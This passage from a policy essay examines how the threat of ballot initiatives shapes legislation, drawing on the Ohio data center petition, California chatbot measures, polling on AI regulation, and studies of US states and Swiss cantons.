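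The measure never went to a vote, so nobody knows whether Californians would have wanted to reverse the restructuring. Legislators seeking a deal with the campaign would also have struggled to find a compromise. They could have tightened oversight of future conversions, but a threat like this is hard to bargain over, even when a rich donor makes it credible, because the proponents' main target was a conversion that had already taken place.

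### Ohio's data center amendment

Ohio has around 200 data centers and ranks among the top five states. Hall (2026), in a summary for Ohio State University, describes rural communities divided between people who welcome the economic activity and people who fear for farmland, water and electricity prices. A group of residents proposed an amendment to the state constitution that would ban any new data center using more than 25 megawatts, which the campaign compares to the consumption of a small town. (The text refers to 25 megawatts "a month", although a megawatt measures the rate of use at any moment, so a court might have to decide what the limit means.)

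Ohio's attorney general received the petition on March 16, 2026, and county boards verified the first 1,000 signatures the state requires before the main drive can begin, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center*. That left about three months before the July 1 deadline. The campaign, Conserve Ohio, needed about 413,000 valid signatures, or 10 percent of the last vote for governor, from at least half of the state's 88 counties. WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026) reported that the campaign's workers were all volunteers and quoted one organizer as saying they had "never done nothing like this before".

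The data center ballot campaign needed about 32,000 signatures a week. After six weeks it had roughly 27,000 in total, according to VW Independent's *Data center ballot issue falling short* (2026). By June 21 it had 76,626, and the campaign said it would aim for the 2027 ballot instead. At California's average price, paid circulators would have charged about $6.2 million to collect the required signatures.

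The campaign to ban data centers in Ohio fell short more because of weak organisation than public opinion, since people who dislike data centers sign a petition only if someone brings it to them. The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026) reports that the campaign had collected 1,431 of the 19,674 signatures it sought in three counties in and around the Mahoning Valley, where nine communities had already halted data center construction or approvals.

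The volunteers sped up, from about 4,500 signatures a week in the first six weeks to about 10,000 a week in the next five. If they kept to the faster pace, they would reach 413,000 in February 2027, but they also need extra signatures to make up for invalid ones. Kasler (2026) reported in *Amendment to abolish Ohio property taxes won't be on fall ballot* that the leader of that campaign, another volunteer-scale effort, wanted 620,000 signatures before submitting and fell short. At the faster pace, Conserve Ohio would reach 620,000 around the beginning of July 2027, when the next deadline is likely to fall. From 2010 to 2024, an average of 12.5 initiatives a year were filed in Ohio and 0.7 reached the statewide ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio 2025 ballot measures*.

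### What Ohio's legislators did

In early June, while the petition was still circulating, legislative leaders tried to rush a data center bill through both houses, possibly within 48 hours, as Donaldson (2026) reported in *Ohio lawmakers introduce, may advance data center bill within 48 hours*. The bill, an amended version of House Bill 646, would have put data centers in their own electricity rate class, which lets regulators charge them separately from households. It would also have capped local tax abatements at 50 percent and regulated the water data centers take in and discharge.

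Negotiations over Ohio's effort to regulate data centers collapsed on the night of June 10 after some House members objected to extending a state sales tax break for the facilities, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). Republican senator Brian Chavez argued that decades-long commitments limited what the legislature could do. Tomich (2026), in *Tax dispute derails Ohio effort to regulate data centers*, expected the deadlock to delay action until at least the fall. A freeze on the tax break for new projects continued, having begun in May, and in August Governor Mike DeWine said he would leave the matter to his successor, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026).

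The June bill was probably not a concession to the petitioners. News reports had made it clear by mid-May that the petition would almost certainly miss the 2026 ballot. Legislators had plenty of other reasons to act, since data centers were among the main issues in the coming election and towns across the state were passing moratoriums. The bill dealt with prices, taxes and water but let companies build data centers of any size, so it gave the petitioners little of what they wanted. When the talks failed, legislators could go home without much risk, because the earliest possible vote on the amendment was more than a year away.

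### The local votes of November 2026

A local petition needs far fewer signatures than a statewide one, so local opponents of data centers reached the ballot much more easily. On November 3, 2026, 18 Ohio communities voted on 21 questions about data centers, more than half of the 41 such measures that Rogelberg (2026) counted nationwide in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*. The side that wanted limits won every one of them.

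| Place | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perry | Financial guarantees from data centers that take tax breaks | More than 87% in favour |
| Trenton | Ban | About 80% in favour |
| Wilmington | Four rezonings to allow a data center | About 80% against each |
| Piqua | Ban | About 2 to 1 in favour |

Nine communities passed initiatives modeled on the statewide amendment, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. That makes the results unusually direct evidence of the amendment's chance of winning. An Ohio amendment needs only a simple majority, so the statewide measure could finish 15 points below the Piqua ban and still pass.

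The amendment could easily do worse than the local measures, though. The communities that held those votes were not a random sample of the state, since companies had proposed or begun data centers in or near several of them and opponents had already organized. Voters were also deciding about their own surroundings. Similarly, a Gallup poll published in May found about 70 percent of Americans opposed to data centers in their local area. Someone who votes against a data center in Trenton may not mind one at the other end of the state, or may think a town that wants the tax revenue should be free to have one. A statewide vote would also draw a far more expensive opposing campaign. The local results make a majority for the amendment likely, but the margin would probably be much narrower.

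Local officials also risk losing their seats. Piqua's voters recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice-mayor, for approving a data center for Meta. State legislators may therefore regulate because they fear for their own seats, whether or not Conserve Ohio finishes its petition.

In Mason, Michigan, a petition led the city council to repeal a data center ordinance that opponents thought inadequate. Supporters of a referendum submitted 700 signatures, and on March 16, 2026, the council voted 4 to 2 for repeal without waiting for a popular vote. Mayor Russell Whipple, who voted for repeal, worried that waiting would limit the council's options. He pointed out that after repeal the council could "re-enact it at the next meeting" or pass a different ordinance, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The petitioners' threat was credible and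 they got the repeal, but the council made no promise about what would replace the ordinance.

After the November results, Conserve Ohio told elected officials, "You cannot look away now," and urged Ohioans to press the legislature for a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year. That demand was much smaller than a permanent constitutional ban, so it gave legislators something to settle for. *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (Donaldson, 2026) reported that, as of November 23, legislators were still debating whether to end the tax incentives.

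The same election made the petition harder to complete. Turnout in November was a record, as Kasler (2026) noted in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, and the signature requirement rises with turnout. Every additional 100,000 votes for governor add 10,000 required signatures, or about another week of work at the volunteers' best pace.

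## What happens when nobody is sure what voters want

In Gerber's model, legislators know where the median voter stands and can work out exactly how much to concede. On a new subject, real legislators may know very little about what voters want. Hug expected governments to know voters' wishes fairly well on familiar issues, and thought the threat of an initiative might help them learn those wishes on new ones. Legislators who debated companion chatbots in 2025 had few polls on the subject and no earlier popular vote to go by.

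Matsusaka and McCarty (2001), in *Political resource allocation*, modeled how initiatives affect policy when voters' preferences are uncertain. In their model, the initiative always makes the median voter better off if legislators are faithful, meaning they try to pass what that voter wants. If legislators "shirk" by pursuing some other aim, and voters' preferences are uncertain, the initiative can lead them to choose policies farther from the median voter's ideal point. Earlier work had suggested that competition from initiatives brings laws closer to that point.

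The result for faithful legislators makes sense because a popular vote gives the median voter an extra option without removing any. A faithful legislature has no reason to prevent a vote by passing a law it thinks is worse for voters, and it can use the initiative to find out what they want. Suppose the median voter is at 9 with probability 0.7 and at 5 with probability 0.3, and a group at 10 is ready to file. (The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative, not from the paper.) Without the initiative, the legislature's best guess is 9, which is 1.2 points off on average. With it, the legislature can pass 5. If voters are at 5, the law matches their preference. If they are at 9, the group files a measure at 10 and wins, which leaves the law 1 point off. The average error falls to 0.7.

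In *Direct Democracy and Political Economy*, Matsusaka reports a study of 4,192 votes that legislators in 10 states cast on 33 laws. Opponents later forced a referendum on each law, so he could compare each legislator's vote with the majority in his or her own district. The two matched 66 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The legislator's own ideology explained the votes better than local opinion did. Legislators may follow voters more closely on ordinary bills, since laws that provoke a referendum are unusually contentious, but AI rules could well be contentious too.

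### A legislature that concedes too much

Now the legislature has a view of its own. It wants 4, the only organized group wants 10, and a petition costs the group 1 point. The median voter wants 9 with probability 0.8 and 5 with probability 0.2. Only the group knows which, as in Hug's model, where the group studies its one issue full time and legislators can't.

If the legislature knew that the median voter was at 9, it would pass a law at 8.5, because the strictest measure voters would then accept is 9.5 and the group's gain would only equal its cost. If it knew that the median voter was at 5, a law at 4.5 would be enough. Since it doesn't know, it has to pick one law for both cases.

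| Law the legislature passes | Outcome if the median voter is at 9 | Outcome if the median voter is at 5 | Average distance from the legislature's ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Group wins a measure at 10 | Group wins a measure at 6 | 5.2 |
| 4.5 | Group wins a measure at 10 | Law stays at 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 8.5 | Law stays at 8.5 | Law stays at 8.5 | 4.5 |

The legislature's best choice is to accept a law at 8.5, far stricter than it wants, because the alternative is a four-in-five chance of ending up at 10.

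The threat still helps voters a great deal on average. Without it, the law would be at 4, and its average distance from the median voter would be 4.2 points instead of 1.1. But if the median voter is at 5, the law ends up 3.5 points away, when it would have been 1 point away with no threat. Because nobody files a measure, legislators never see the election result that would have shown them their mistake.

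An industry group might not fix this. Suppose a group with an ideal point of 0 challenges the law at 8.5. Voters at 5 will accept anything down to 1.5, so the group proposes 1.5. The law would again be 3.5 points from what voters want, this time on the other side.

The group in this example knows more than the legislature, but this makes little difference. Hug describes a 1998 draft of Matsusaka and McCarty's paper in which the group and the legislature are equally unsure what voters want. With the same numbers, the group would then have to allow for a one-in-five chance of losing, and the legislature could deter it with a law at about 8.4.

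### When the threat does harm

In the published model, the threat of a popular vote can hurt voters only if their preferences are uncertain and legislators have aims of their own. Even then it may help voters, as it does on average in the case above. It is most likely to hurt them on average when the legislature's position is already close to what they want but legislators badly want to avoid a ballot fight.

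Suppose the legislature wants a law at 6, and there is a 45 percent chance that voters want 9 and a 55 percent chance that they want 5. A ballot defeat would lose the legislature 2 points on top of the change in the law. If it passes 6 and voters want 9, the group wins a measure at 10 and the legislature loses 6 points, so its average loss from passing 6 is 2.7. If it concedes 8.5, it loses only 2.5, so it concedes. The law is then an average of 2.15 points from what voters want, compared with 1.9 if the initiative did not exist. If the legislature had passed 6 and let the group file, the law would have ended up 1 point from what voters want in either case.

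Legislators who are unsure what voters want may respond to the threat of a popular vote by agreeing to a strict AI bill that most voters would have rejected. Matsusaka notes that uncertainty about a policy's consequences can have the same effect as uncertainty about voters. For example, a parent may be certain that children need protection from chatbots but have no idea whether software that estimates a user's age works. Another study that Matsusaka lists used California propositions from 1986 to 2020 and estimated that 74 percent of voters gave significant weight to the common good. Such voters might change their minds about a chatbot rule after one good news story on how it had worked elsewhere.

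Uncertainty also helps explain why measures reach the ballot at all, which never happens in the model with complete information. If the chance that voters are at 9 in the first example were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the legislature would do better to pass 4.5 and risk a ballot measure, even though seven times out of ten the group would win one at 10. Consistent with this, Matsusaka and McCarty found that initiatives were more common in states with more diverse populations, where the median voter's position is presumably harder to predict. Diverse states may also have more groups with something to propose.

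Robinson is skeptical because 27 of the 28 measures he considered won more than 55 percent of the vote, which suggests that legislators could have known what the majority thought. His point is fair for those measures, though a wide margin looks more predictable after the election than before it. Legislators who did know must have held out for some other reason, such as their own views or a blocked bill.

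### How legislators find out

Accurate information benefits both legislators and voters. If a poll in the first example revealed the median voter's position, the legislature would pass 8.5 or 4.5, depending on the result. On average, the law would be 3.7 from the legislature's ideal point instead of 4.5, and 0.5 from the median voter's instead of 1.1. Only the group would lose, because it could no longer get a law at 8.5 when the median voter is at 5. A proponent that suspects voters are less strict than legislators think therefore has a reason to keep its polls private, while a company on the other side has a reason to publish its own.

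Earlier votes are the best evidence, since they record how people responded to a specific text after a real campaign. Even a losing measure can influence legislators, who can infer from a 48 percent vote that a milder version might pass. Matsusaka cites research by Kousser and colleagues which found that legislators do change their positions after such results. He also reports a survey by Gerber in which businesses and other groups said their most important reason for putting measures on the ballot was to show the legislature that their proposal had support, which they ranked above passing it. Some of those groups had presumably lost and may have given this reason to explain a defeat, but spending millions on a signal could be reasonable if legislators pay attention.

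Legislators can learn from votes in other states, but no state had voted on an initiative regulating AI when the California chatbot measures were filed. Californians could have been the first, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. The closest substitute is the series of local votes on data centers in November 2026. Legislators learned from those votes that people dislike large industrial buildings near their homes, but learned little about whether voters want age checks on chatbots.

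A signature drive is weaker evidence of what voters want than a vote is. Key and Crouch, writing about California in 1938, thought that an initiative campaign could show legislators that a proposal would suit public opinion "with certain alteration", and show its backers that they would not get everything they asked for. But a proposal that most people oppose can still qualify for the ballot if its backers pay enough people to collect signatures.

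The cost of a petition doesn't make it reliable evidence of what voters want. Suppose legislators in the first example take a completed petition as proof that voters are at 9 and raise their law from 4.5 to at least 8.5. A group that knows voters are at 5 would still spend 1 point on a petition that gains it 4. A completed petition distinguishes voters at 9 from voters at 5 only if it costs more than the concession it could win. It does show that the group has money or volunteers and cares about the subject. A large volunteer drive is somewhat better evidence of public feeling than a paid one, though Conserve Ohio's volunteers fell far short of the signatures they needed on an issue that then won in every town that voted on it.

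### What polls show about AI rules

National polls in 2026 found large majorities for more regulation. Navigator Research, a progressive-aligned polling project, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, described in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), asked about a regulator. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors stronger rules, asked about checks on the most advanced models, according to News Radio 920's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). The table lists these polls alongside the two sets of 2025 answers on chatbots discussed earlier.

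| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Whether AI needs more or less regulation | 66% more, 12% less |
| Harvard and Harris, reported October 2026 | Regulation by a bipartisan government agency | 74% in favor |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A formal review process for advanced models | 68% in favor |
| Poll cited by MultiState, 2025 | Whether AI companies should be liable for various kinds of chatbot advice | 72% to 79% in favor |
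| Klaus and colleagues, California, 2025 | Concern about family members using AI for companionship | 46% concerned, 43% not |

The advocacy group's figure falls between the other two national figures, so it doesn't look inflated. In the Navigator poll, 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation, and overall support had risen six points since December 2025. Legislators in either party therefore have some reason to worry about a popular vote on AI.

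Poll questions about whether voters want more AI regulation show which direction voters favor much better than how far they want to go. If 66 percent want more regulation, the median voter's ideal point is above the law in force, and some stricter measure could win. Suppose the law is at 5 on a scale where higher numbers are stricter. If the median voter is at 5.5, every measure above 6 loses, and if the median voter is at 8, even a measure at 10 wins. In both cases, most voters would tell a pollster that they want more regulation. The wording also matters, because "bipartisan" makes an agency sound more attractive. Navigator found that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI, so someone could want more regulation and still dislike a measure that gives the job to a state official.

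There is less evidence on children. In August, Gardenswartz (2026) reported in *Poll* that a growing majority of US voters were concerned about AI's effect on learning and that Americans wanted stronger rules for AI in schools. School rules are a different subject from companion chatbots at home. The 2025 liability question comes close to asking about a private right of action but leaves out time limits and age checks. Klaus and colleagues asked how people felt, not what the law should be. From these polls, a legislator in Sacramento could be fairly confident that voters wanted something stricter than SB 243 but would have to guess how much stricter.

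### From a poll to a ballot result

Support for a measure in a poll often shrinks before the vote, partly because voters eventually have to judge a specific text. The California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) gives the title and summary that signers of the February measure would have read. The title is about as favorable as a proponent could hope for, but the first requirement listed is that providers use technology to estimate each user's age. The list goes on to annual risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits reported to the attorney general. An adult who told a pollster that AI needs more regulation may not have had age estimation in mind.

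A campaign then gives people reasons to vote no. Opponents can support a popular goal, such as keeping children safe, and still argue that the measure is badly written, costly or a threat to privacy. de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser found in two separate analyses that spending in favor of an initiative substantially raises its chance of passing and that opposition spending lowers it. A measure that starts at 66 percent fails if a quarter of its supporters change their minds. AI companies could afford an opposition campaign, though the merged California measure is a special case because OpenAI supported it.

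Confused or undecided voters also tend to be cautious. In the Navigator poll, 22 percent of respondents wanted neither more nor less regulation or had no opinion. If they all voted against a measure, it could lose only one in four of its supporters before failing. One of the studies Matsusaka lists found that approval rates fall as the number of propositions on the ballot rises, perhaps because voters get tired of approving measures after reading a dozen of them. If a chatbot initiative had qualified in 2026, it would have been the fifteenth statewide measure on California's ballot.

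Past results suggest that initiatives often lose support before the vote. Slightly more than 40 percent of state initiatives passed between 1981 and 1990, according to figures from Gerber cited by Hug. In Switzerland, 12 of the 116 national initiatives that went to a vote between 1891 and 1994 passed. Most proponents would not pay for a petition without some reason to think their idea was popular, so many of the losing measures probably began with a lead.

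Support in the polls doesn't always shrink by the time people vote. Ohio's local votes went against data centers by margins about as wide as Gallup's national poll had suggested. But those campaigns were short and local, and residents could judge the question from what they saw around them. A statewide measure on chatbots would have involved a longer text, more money and a product whose risks many voters had only read about, so legislators had good reason to discount a lead in the polls.

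## What studies of the states and Swiss cantons have measured

Nobody can observe what legislators would have passed if no popular vote had been possible, so researchers estimate the initiative's indirect effect by comparing states that have the initiative with states that don't. If laws in initiative states are closer to what voters want, even on issues that never reached the ballot, the threat of a vote may be the reason. But those states may already have been different before they adopted the initiative.

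Gerber's 1996 article on parental consent for teenage abortions was an early test of whether initiative rules affect the laws legislatures pass. She used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The factors were the median voter's preference, the state's initiative rules and other state characteristics. Gerber found that consent laws passed by legislatures in initiative states reflected the median voter's preference more closely than those passed in other states.

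The study of parental consent laws for abortion covered a subject on which legislators often went against their voters. Matsusaka (2010), in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, later found that 54 percent of states had no parental consent law although a majority wanted one. But a study of one issue has at most 50 cases, and views on abortion vary with religion and region. Most initiative states are in the West, so anything else those states have in common could also explain the result.

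### Two ways to compare laws with opinion

Much of the research measures responsiveness, which is how much policy changes when opinion changes, estimated as the slope in a regression of policy on opinion. In *Gun Behind the Door?* (1996), Lascher, Hagen and Rochlin found that state policy was no more responsive to opinion where the initiative was available, which contradicts Gerber's result.

A steeper slope doesn't necessarily bring laws closer to what voters want, though. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, gives an example with the minimum wage, in which voters in two states each come to want one dollar more:

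| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Wage that voters want | Rises from $10 to $11 | Rises from $8 to $9 |
| Actual minimum wage | Stays at $11 | Rises from $11 to $12 |
| Change in policy per dollar of change in opinion | $0 | $1 |
| Final gap between policy and opinion | $0 | $3 |

State B is perfectly responsive but ends up $3 away from what its voters want, while State A gives its voters exactly what they want without changing anything.

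Matsusaka used the 4,192 legislators' votes described earlier to test whether slopes are a good enough guide in practice. He calculated the slope and the share of votes that matched the district's majority for each of the 33 laws in each house, and found no clear relation between the two across the 66 pairs. When he compared groups of legislators, such as men and women, the group with the steeper slope sometimes matched its voters more often and sometimes less often.

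A study that finds equal slopes in two groups of states can't show that their laws are equally close to what voters want, which weakens the case against the initiative. The same problem weakens some of the favourable evidence. Matsusaka notes that the estimates in Gerber's 1999 book, *The Populist Paradox*, also rest on slopes.

Some studies measure congruence, which is whether a state's law on an issue matches the majority opinion of its voters. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies, from abortion to health care and education. They found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority only half the time. Both can be true. If states adopt a rule only when 70 percent of voters want it, for example, policy depends heavily on opinion, but every state with support between 50 and 70 percent goes against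 its majority.

### Counting the matches

Congruence is difficult to measure for something like a tax rate, because the researcher would have to know the exact rate the median voter wants. Matsusaka avoided this problem in 2010 by choosing issues with two possible outcomes, such as allowing or banning the death penalty, so that he needed to know only which side had the majority. He took ten such issues from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, which gave him 500 combinations of state and issue.

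State law matched majority opinion in 59 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin flip. The rate ranged from 88 percent for same-sex marriage to 32 percent for term limits. Studies that directly compared specific policies with majority opinion have generally found that they match about half the time, according to Matsusaka (2025).

In states with the initiative, 63.9 percent of laws matched majority opinion, compared with 54.1 percent elsewhere. When Matsusaka controlled for the size of the majority, the issue, and each state's population, education level, region, age and method of choosing judges, the gap grew to 18 or 19 percentage points. Requiring judges to stand for re-election was associated with a gain of 11 to 13 points, though that estimate was less certain. He found no reliable link between how often laws matched majority opinion and limits on campaign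 contributions, public funding of campaigns or independent redistricting commissions. If his estimates are right, the initiative does more to align laws with majority opinion than these more widely discussed reforms.

The surveys were designed to represent the whole country, and they had too few respondents for about a third of the combinations of state and issue. Matsusaka filled these gaps with estimates based on the state's general ideology. The method tolerates errors in these estimates fairly well, because an error matters only if it misidentifies which side has the majority. On same-sex marriage, his figures agreed with separate state polls about the majority view in all but two states.

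His choice of issues is a bigger concern. Most were social questions, and the majority held the conservative position in 86 percent of the combinations. Any state that tended to pass conservative laws, for whatever reason, would score well on congruence. Matsusaka later found that initiative states were 16 points more likely to have the conservative policy, and that this was why their laws matched opinion more often. A threat from conservative voters could explain this, but so could some older difference in how those states are governed. Studying issues on which most voters held the liberal position would help to tell these explanations apart.

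### Separating the threat from the vote

The 2010 study counted every law in an initiative state, including those that voters had passed themselves. To isolate the effect of the threat, Matsusaka reexamined nine of the issues as of 2006 in a 2014 study, separating out those on which a state's voters had approved an initiative. The other issues in initiative states show what happens when the initiative is available but voters haven't used it successfully.

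| Situation | Laws that matched the majority |
|---|---|
| State has no initiative | 46.9% |
| State has the initiative, but voters approved none on this issue | 56.1% |
| Voters approved an initiative on this issue | 78.0% |

With controls for public opinion and other state characteristics, having the initiative available added 9 percentage points to the chance that a law matched the majority's view, and an approved measure added another 26. Matsusaka concluded that the direct effect of approved measures is about three times as large as the effect of the threat, and that models in which the initiative works only as a threat leave out most of its effect.

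His figures can also be read another way. In initiative states, voters had approved a measure in only about a quarter of the combinations of state and issue. Averaged over all of these combinations, the 26-point effect of an approved measure falls to about 6 points, while the threat's 9-point effect applies to every combination. On the issue it covers, an approved measure therefore has a much larger effect than a threat, but on these figures the threat accounts for more than half of the overall difference between initiative states and other states.

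The 9 points are a threat effect only by inference, because Matsusaka didn't record whether anyone had threatened an initiative on a particular issue. He measured the difference that remained between initiative states and other states after his controls, and some of it may have nothing to do with threats. He points out that initiative campaigns may make voters better informed and that the initiative may encourage interest groups to form, both of which could change laws. The estimate is also imprecise, since it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The difference between the direct and indirect effects just misses that level.

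Term limits contribute more to the findings than any other issue, and initiatives on them reached the ballot in 21 states. When Matsusaka left them out, the estimate for approved measures became larger but so uncertain that he couldn't distinguish it from zero. One would expect a threat to fail on this issue, because a legislator who gives in has to give up a career. Legislators rarely have such a personal stake in the rules for chatbots, so a threat might be more likely to work there.

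An approved initiative doesn't always change the outcome. Voters banned same-sex marriage by initiative in 11 states, but legislatures put similar measures on the ballot in 19 others, so some of the 11 would probably have adopted the ban without the initiative.

Matsusaka also found that states where voters had rejected a conservative initiative were 21 percentage points less likely to have the conservative policy than states with no initiative at all. He suggests that a group with a weak case would do better to keep it hidden than to have voters reject it. The estimate is based on only about 20 cases, and voters who reject a conservative measure may be more liberal than the surveys showed. Still, the finding gives proponents who doubt they would win a vote a reason to settle for a modest bill.

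### Why other researchers found no gain

Lax and Phillips also counted matches instead of comparing slopes, but they did not confirm that the initiative raises congruence. In a 2009 paper that Matsusaka discusses, they found a negative link between the two that was not statistically significant.

Matsusaka suspects that his results differ from Lax and Phillips's because they controlled for whether a state limits its legislators' terms. Most states with term limits adopted them through initiatives, so this control removes some of the initiative's own effect, much as comparing only equally fit people would hide some of the effect of exercise on heart disease. When Matsusaka added the same control to his own regressions, his estimate for the initiative fell by about a quarter, which is too little to account for the whole disagreement.

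Whether it is a mistake to control for term limits depends on the question. An estimate of the initiative's total effect on state government should leave the control out. But it may be useful for testing whether legislators give way to the threat of a vote on a particular bill, since term limits can change how legislators behave on every issue, whether or not anyone threatens an initiative. Lax and Phillips's result is therefore more relevant to bargaining over a bill than Matsusaka's criticism suggests.

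The choice of issues probably explains some of the remaining difference between the studies. The initiative is more likely to affect ten prominent, mostly social issues than 39 policies in eight areas, many of which no group would ever take to the ballot. The size of the majority also matters in Matsusaka's data. When at least 80 percent of voters were on one side, 82 percent of initiative states had the policy the majority wanted, compared with 46 percent of other states. The gap was small when opinion was closely divided. A sample with many closely divided issues would therefore show little effect even if the initiative worked as Matsusaka believes.

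### States that were already different

Comparing states before and after they adopted the initiative would deal with many of these problems, but few states have adopted it in the period for which good data exist. South Dakota was the first in 1898, and most of the others followed within 20 years. Only five have adopted it since 1918, most recently Mississippi in 1992. Researchers therefore have to compare states that have the initiative with states that don't, and the two groups may have differed for more than a century.

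Matsusaka points out that states adopted the initiative long before the policies he studied, so recent congruence cannot have caused its adoption. But a state whose voters were unusually distrustful of politicians in 1910 might have both adopted the initiative and kept close control of its legislators ever since. Controlling for political culture and for being in the West made no material difference to his results, but such measures are crude.

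The clearest evidence of older differences comes from public spending, because spending records go back much further than polls. Matsusaka (1995) found that initiative states had budgets about 4 percent smaller than other states between 1960 and 1990, and at least ten later studies also found that they taxed and spent less. Berry (2014), in *Direct versus Representative Democracy*, easily reproduced the result with data from 1970 to 2003, finding that state and local governments in initiative states spent about $163 less per person in 2000 dollars.

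Berry then found that the gap came mostly from state aid to local school districts. Education records from the late 1880s, before any state had the initiative, show that the states that would later adopt it were already giving less state money to schools. Their total school funding, which includes local money, was at first higher than elsewhere and fell behind only late in the 20th century, decades after they had adopted the initiative. So part of the modern gap is older than the initiative, and another part appeared so late that it's hard to see how the initiative could have caused it directly.

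Other researchers have tried to correct for such differences statistically. Marschall and Ruhil's *Fiscal Effects of the Voter Initiative Reconsidered* (2005) used data from 1960 to 2000 to estimate jointly what led states to adopt the initiative and how it then affected their budgets. After allowing for the factors that predicted adoption, it found that the initiative raised revenue and spending. This result depends on correctly explaining why states adopted the initiative, which is difficult to check a century later. Heim and Marxer's *Direct Democracy and State Government Finances* (2025) found that adopting citizen-initiated measures had no significant effect on state finances.

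Studies that handled the same problem in three different ways have thus found a negative effect, a positive effect and no effect. Marschall and Ruhil's data overlap almost completely with those of the studies that found lower spending, so their disagreement must come mainly from the method. Opposite results for different periods would be less surprising, because a threat that moves laws toward the median voter could raise spending when voters want more and lower it when they want less. Matsusaka found that initiative states spent more than others in the early 20th century.

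The congruence studies have had no comparable check. Berry could look up what states spent on schools in 1890, but there were no opinion polls then to show whether the laws of states that later adopted the initiative already matched what their voters wanted. Because his corrections changed the spending results so much, the 9 points that Matsusaka attributes to the threat could be far too high or far too low.

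### The Swiss cantons

All 26 Swiss cantons, roughly equivalent to American states, have the initiative, but some make it much easier to use than others. They also differ less from one another than American states do. In *The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy*, Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016) used the cantons to test whether the initiative and the referendum matter more when politicians disagree with voters.

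Researchers chose ten policies that a Swiss canton either has or lacks, such as smoking bans and voting rights for foreigners. In 2012 they surveyed 1,507 voters across the country, and in 2013 they put the same questions to cantonal politicians, 431 of whom gave usable answers. Because the voter sample included very few people from the smallest cantons, the researchers estimated opinion in each canton indirectly. They divided voters into 192 types by gender, age, education and the kind of place they lived in, and estimated how likely each type was to support a policy, using the answers of similar people nationwide. They then weighted the types by their numbers in each canton's census. Many researchers now use this method, including Lax and Phillips.

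A test covering 260 combinations of canton and policy then used an index of how easy it was to force a popular vote, based on factors such as the number of signatures required and the time allowed. The table compares a canton where forcing a vote is very easy with one where it is very hard.

| Gap between government and voters | Extra chance that the law matches the majority | 95% confidence interval |
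|---|---|---|
| None, because both have the same majority view | 16.8 points | 0 to 35 points |
| 10 points, with majorities on opposite sides | 40.7 points | 17 to 58 points |

Direct democracy helped most where the government disagreed with voters, as one would expect from Gerber's model. Leemann and Wasserfallen's explanation is that when the disagreement is small, the government can't be sure it exists and voters won't bother with a petition.

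Leemann and Wasserfallen also tested whether direct-democratic rights had an effect only when voters used them. Cantons that had voted on a policy in the previous three years were no more likely than others to follow the majority on it, and a longer period gave the same result. This is some of the best evidence for an indirect effect, because it suggests that governments adjusted their policies without a vote. It seems to conflict with Matsusaka's finding that most of the effect comes from approved measures, but the two studies counted different things. Matsusaka counted measures that voters had approved at any time up to 2006, while Leemann and Wasserfallen counted all recent votes, including those that failed, and most Swiss initiatives fail.

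To account for older differences between cantons, Leemann and Wasserfallen used each canton's direct-democracy rules at the end of the 19th century to predict its rules in 2010, then estimated the effect of the predicted rules. The results hardly changed. Modern policy can't have influenced rules written that long ago. However, the method works only if the old rules affect modern policy solely through the modern ones. Leemann and Wasserfallen say they can't think of another path, but a political culture that gave citizens strong rights in the 1890s may also have produced attentive governments in the 2010s. Another reason for caution is that the confidence intervals are wide, since there are only 26 cantons.

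In many Swiss cantons, a new project above a certain cost must go to a popular vote even if nobody petitions for one. Feld and Matsusaka (2002), in *Budget Referendums and Government Spending*, compared cantons with and without this rule from 1980 to 1998 and found that it reduced spending per person by 19 percent in the median canton. Voters approved 86 percent of the 461 projects put to them, so much of the saving probably came from projects that officials had made smaller or never proposed.

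Feld and Matsusaka also found that the compulsory vote reduced spending less in cantons where an initiative was easier to launch. If citizens can easily cancel a project by initiative, officials already have a reason to restrain themselves. This finding fits the idea of an indirect effect well, although a compulsory vote is a much stronger threat than an initiative, which somebody has to pay for.

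### Does it matter how easy an initiative is?

In the models, the threat depends on how much a petition costs. A study that only records whether a state has the initiative treats Florida, where an initiative has to amend the constitution, the same as California, where an initiative can pass a statute. If the models are right, a study that measures cost should find a stronger effect than one that doesn't.

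Studies of American states haven't consistently found that the initiative has a larger effect where it poses a stronger threat. Matsusaka tested whether its effect varied with the signature requirement, or with two indexes of how difficult it is to qualify a measure and how well legislators are insulated from it. None of these was reliably related to how often laws match majority opinion. In his 2010 study, laws matched the majority 55 percent of the time in states that allow only initiated statutes, about the same as in states with no initiative. The figure was 66 percent in states that also allow initiated amendments. Legislators can't repeal an amendment on their own, so it should be the stronger threat, but too few states allow only statutes for the difference to be statistically significant. However, Flavin (2013) found that states where it is easier to put a measure on the ballot, or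 where initiatives are common, tend to give the opinions of richer and poorer citizens more equal weight.

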